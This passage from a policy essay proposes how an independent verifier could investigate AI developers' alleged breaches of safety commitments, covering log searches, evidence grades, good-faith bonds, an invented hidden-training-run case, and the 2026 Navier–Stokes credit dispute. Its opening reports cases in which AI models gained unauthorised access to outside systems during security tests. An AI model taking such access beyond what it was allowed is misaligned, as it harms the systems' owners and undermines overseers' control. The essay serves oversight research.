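Log inspection can fail even when a developer is trying to find the truth. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. In August, while assembling files for METR, it found transcripts that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial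 filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious. A verifier should therefore establish which logs exist before it trusts a search that finds nothing. Power records and cloud bills can reveal computing activity that a developer has not listed.

The grades in the public finding should separate what happened from what the commitment required:

| Finding | When the verifier would use it |
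|---|---|
| Breach confirmed | Records establish the conduct, and the commitment clearly forbids it |
| Conduct confirmed, rule unclear | Records establish the conduct, but the commitment has more than one reasonable reading |
| Breach probable | Most of the evidence supports the claim, but important records are missing |
| Unresolved | The evidence does not clearly favour either side |
| Claim contradicted | Records show that the alleged conduct did not happen |

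A verifier may also need to judge a conclusion separately from the evidence a developer offers for it. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a no. METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests.

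The eighth step follows from the economic models of insider reporting, in which a separate ruling on dishonesty allows heavy penalties without frightening honest employees. To make sure a rival pays the penalty, the verifier could require a good-faith bond, a deposit that the rival loses only after such a ruling. If the bond were $20 million and the money could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year, a six-month case would cost an honest rival $500,000 in lost interest. A lying rival with a 30 per cent chance of being caught would expect to lose another $6 million. Insiders should not have to post a bond, because few could afford one. A rival might then pay an insider to file on its behalf, so insiders would have to disclose any payments.

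### An accusation of a hidden training run

An invented case shows how the steps work together. Under the agreement, developers must declare any training run of more than 10^26 operations before it starts. Further training of the same model counts towards the total, as it does under California's SB 53. Company A reports that Company B secretly trained a model for 60 days on 50,000 chips in a rented data centre. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the total is:

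50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

That is just over the limit. At 38 per cent it would be just under, so the verifier cannot settle the case from the number of chips and days alone.

A discloses that its source is a former B engineer, whom it now employs and whose lawyer it has paid $30,000. It adds that a contractor at the data centre gave the same account, and that B's managers decided to hide the run. The verifier speaks to the engineer without A. She says she saw the run on an internal dashboard but only assumed that managers were hiding it. The contractor says he heard about the run from her, so he is not an independent source. He did see the machines running at nearly full power for two months, but they might have been answering customers' questions.

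The verifier has the data centre's owner secure the computing logs. It then asks every developer in the agreement about its large training runs that spring, so B cannot easily tell that anyone has accused it. B replies that it completed two separate runs, lasting 36 and 24 days. By the same calculation, the runs took about 6.2 × 10^25 and 4.1 × 10^25 operations, each below the limit.

The logs confirm those figures but also show that the second run started from the model the first had produced. B had continued to train one model, and the combined total was over the limit. The verifier reports a confirmed breach. It finds emails in which B's compliance staff counted the runs separately, apparently by mistake, so it reports the allegation of deliberate concealment as unresolved.

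A's notes from its conversation with the engineer include the word "assumed", so its claim about B's managers went further than its source. The verifier has to decide whether A's lawyers were careless or knew they were misrepresenting her. If they were careless, A keeps its bond, but the public report mentions the exaggeration, and the verifier can consider it the next time A complains.

### Records for the Navier–Stokes dispute

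The same approach would suit a real dispute from 2026, although it concerns credit and users' data rather than a safety commitment. On 8 September, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had been working on closely related results and had put unpublished drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

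*A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the two mathematicians had accused OpenAI of combing through their logs to steal their work. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company denied any ties to other research. Buckmaster was more cautious, saying he had no evidence that OpenAI had used their data, according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026).

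OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had accessed the pair's private data. At first it also said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. These statements answer different questions, and a verifier would need different records to check each one:

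| Question | Records to inspect | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone at OpenAI open the drafts? | Access logs for stored Codex sessions, including access by automated systems | A firm answer, if the logs are complete |
| Did the agents see the drafts? | The agents' 2.7 million messages, the files they opened and their saved web pages | A firm answer, if the records are complete |
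| Did the drafts enter the training data? | The users' account settings, lists of training data, and a search for distinctive passages | Good evidence of inclusion, but rewritten text would be easy to miss |
| What had OpenAI heard about the work? | Staff messages from before the project began, and interviews | Whether staff knew the method or only that a solution existed |
| Did the drafts affect the proof? | Saved versions of the model and the agents' working notes | Probably only a partial answer |

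The verifier could start with the account settings, which are the easiest evidence to check. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but it excludes business accounts by default. If the mathematicians' accounts were excluded, and the data lists show that OpenAI honored the exclusion, the verifier could rule out the most plausible way for the drafts to have reached the model.

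Popular AI reports that OpenAI began the project on 1 September after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes. It later connected the rumour to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Such a rumour is valuable even without details of the method, because it gives a company reason to think that a very expensive search may succeed, but acting on it is different from copying a draft.

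The drafts' effect on the proof would be hardest to establish, partly because OpenAI introduced newer versions of the model during the project. The verifier could repeat the search with a version that predates the drafts, but the original search used about 10,000 agents and produced 130 billion tokens (word fragments) of output. A second success would suggest that the agents had not needed the drafts, but a failure would reveal little, since the agents might have been unlucky. Similarities between the two sides' proofs would also be weak evidence, because OpenAI's paper builds on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that anyone could have read.

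Alpöge's job gives Anthropic an interest in the outcome. The verifier should disclose that interest, but it does not change what is in OpenAI's access logs. Anthropic should not see those logs. The mathematicians would have to trust the verifier with dated copies of their drafts.

### Problems the verifier would face

To find breaches that rivals agree to overlook, the verifier would need random inspections and a channel for insiders. The signed statements Scher suggests would also help, because a developer hiding a breach would need five employees in different divisions who were willing to lie, and any of them could later report it.

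An accused developer may respond with a complaint against its accuser. The verifier should accept this complaint, because it may be true, but investigate it on a separate timetable so that the first case isn't delayed. The verifier should also refuse to let the two companies withdraw their complaints as part of a deal. Otherwise, a developer that had committed a breach could file a complaint just so it could offer to drop it if its rival did the same.

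A private verifier would need to be careful about antitrust law, since the immunity for complaints to the government may not protect complaints to a private body. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel electrical conduit and its allies had packed a private standards association's meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative. The U.S. Supreme Court denied the company immunity. Developers that controlled a verifier could similarly use it to block a newcomer, or exchange release plans through it. The risk is smaller if developers have no vote on findings, the verifier never passes one company's secrets to another, and each company decides for itself how to respond to a finding. A law authorising the verifier would provide more protection.

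Leading developers are too few to overwhelm the verifier with the number of their complaints, but a single complaint can require a search of millions of records. The verifier could limit each developer to a few open complaints at a time, which would also encourage developers to choose their strongest. Insiders should face no such limit. In at least 40 per cent of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on a report. A backlog would confirm that doubt, so the verifier needs enough staff to tell every insider promptly whether it has opened an investigation.

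Asking every developer the same question, as in the invented case, may not be enough to hide the insider's identity. Waiting for a routine inspection also helps, though the developer may delete evidence in the meantime. An independent adviser should explain these risks to the insider before the verifier contacts the developer. If the insider then withdraws, the verifier may have to look for the same evidence elsewhere or drop the case.

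Any verifier also depends on whoever gives it money and access. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has still criticised Anthropic in public, and such ties would be hard to avoid in a small field. The power to revoke access is a more serious problem for a verifier whose findings could prevent a developer from launching a product.

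The agreement could give the verifier a right of access that no single developer can cancel, and require each developer to pay a fixed share of its revenue into a common fund. Developers might still fail to pay, as the United States has with the OPCW, so the fund should hold enough in reserve to cover at least a year of the verifier's spending.
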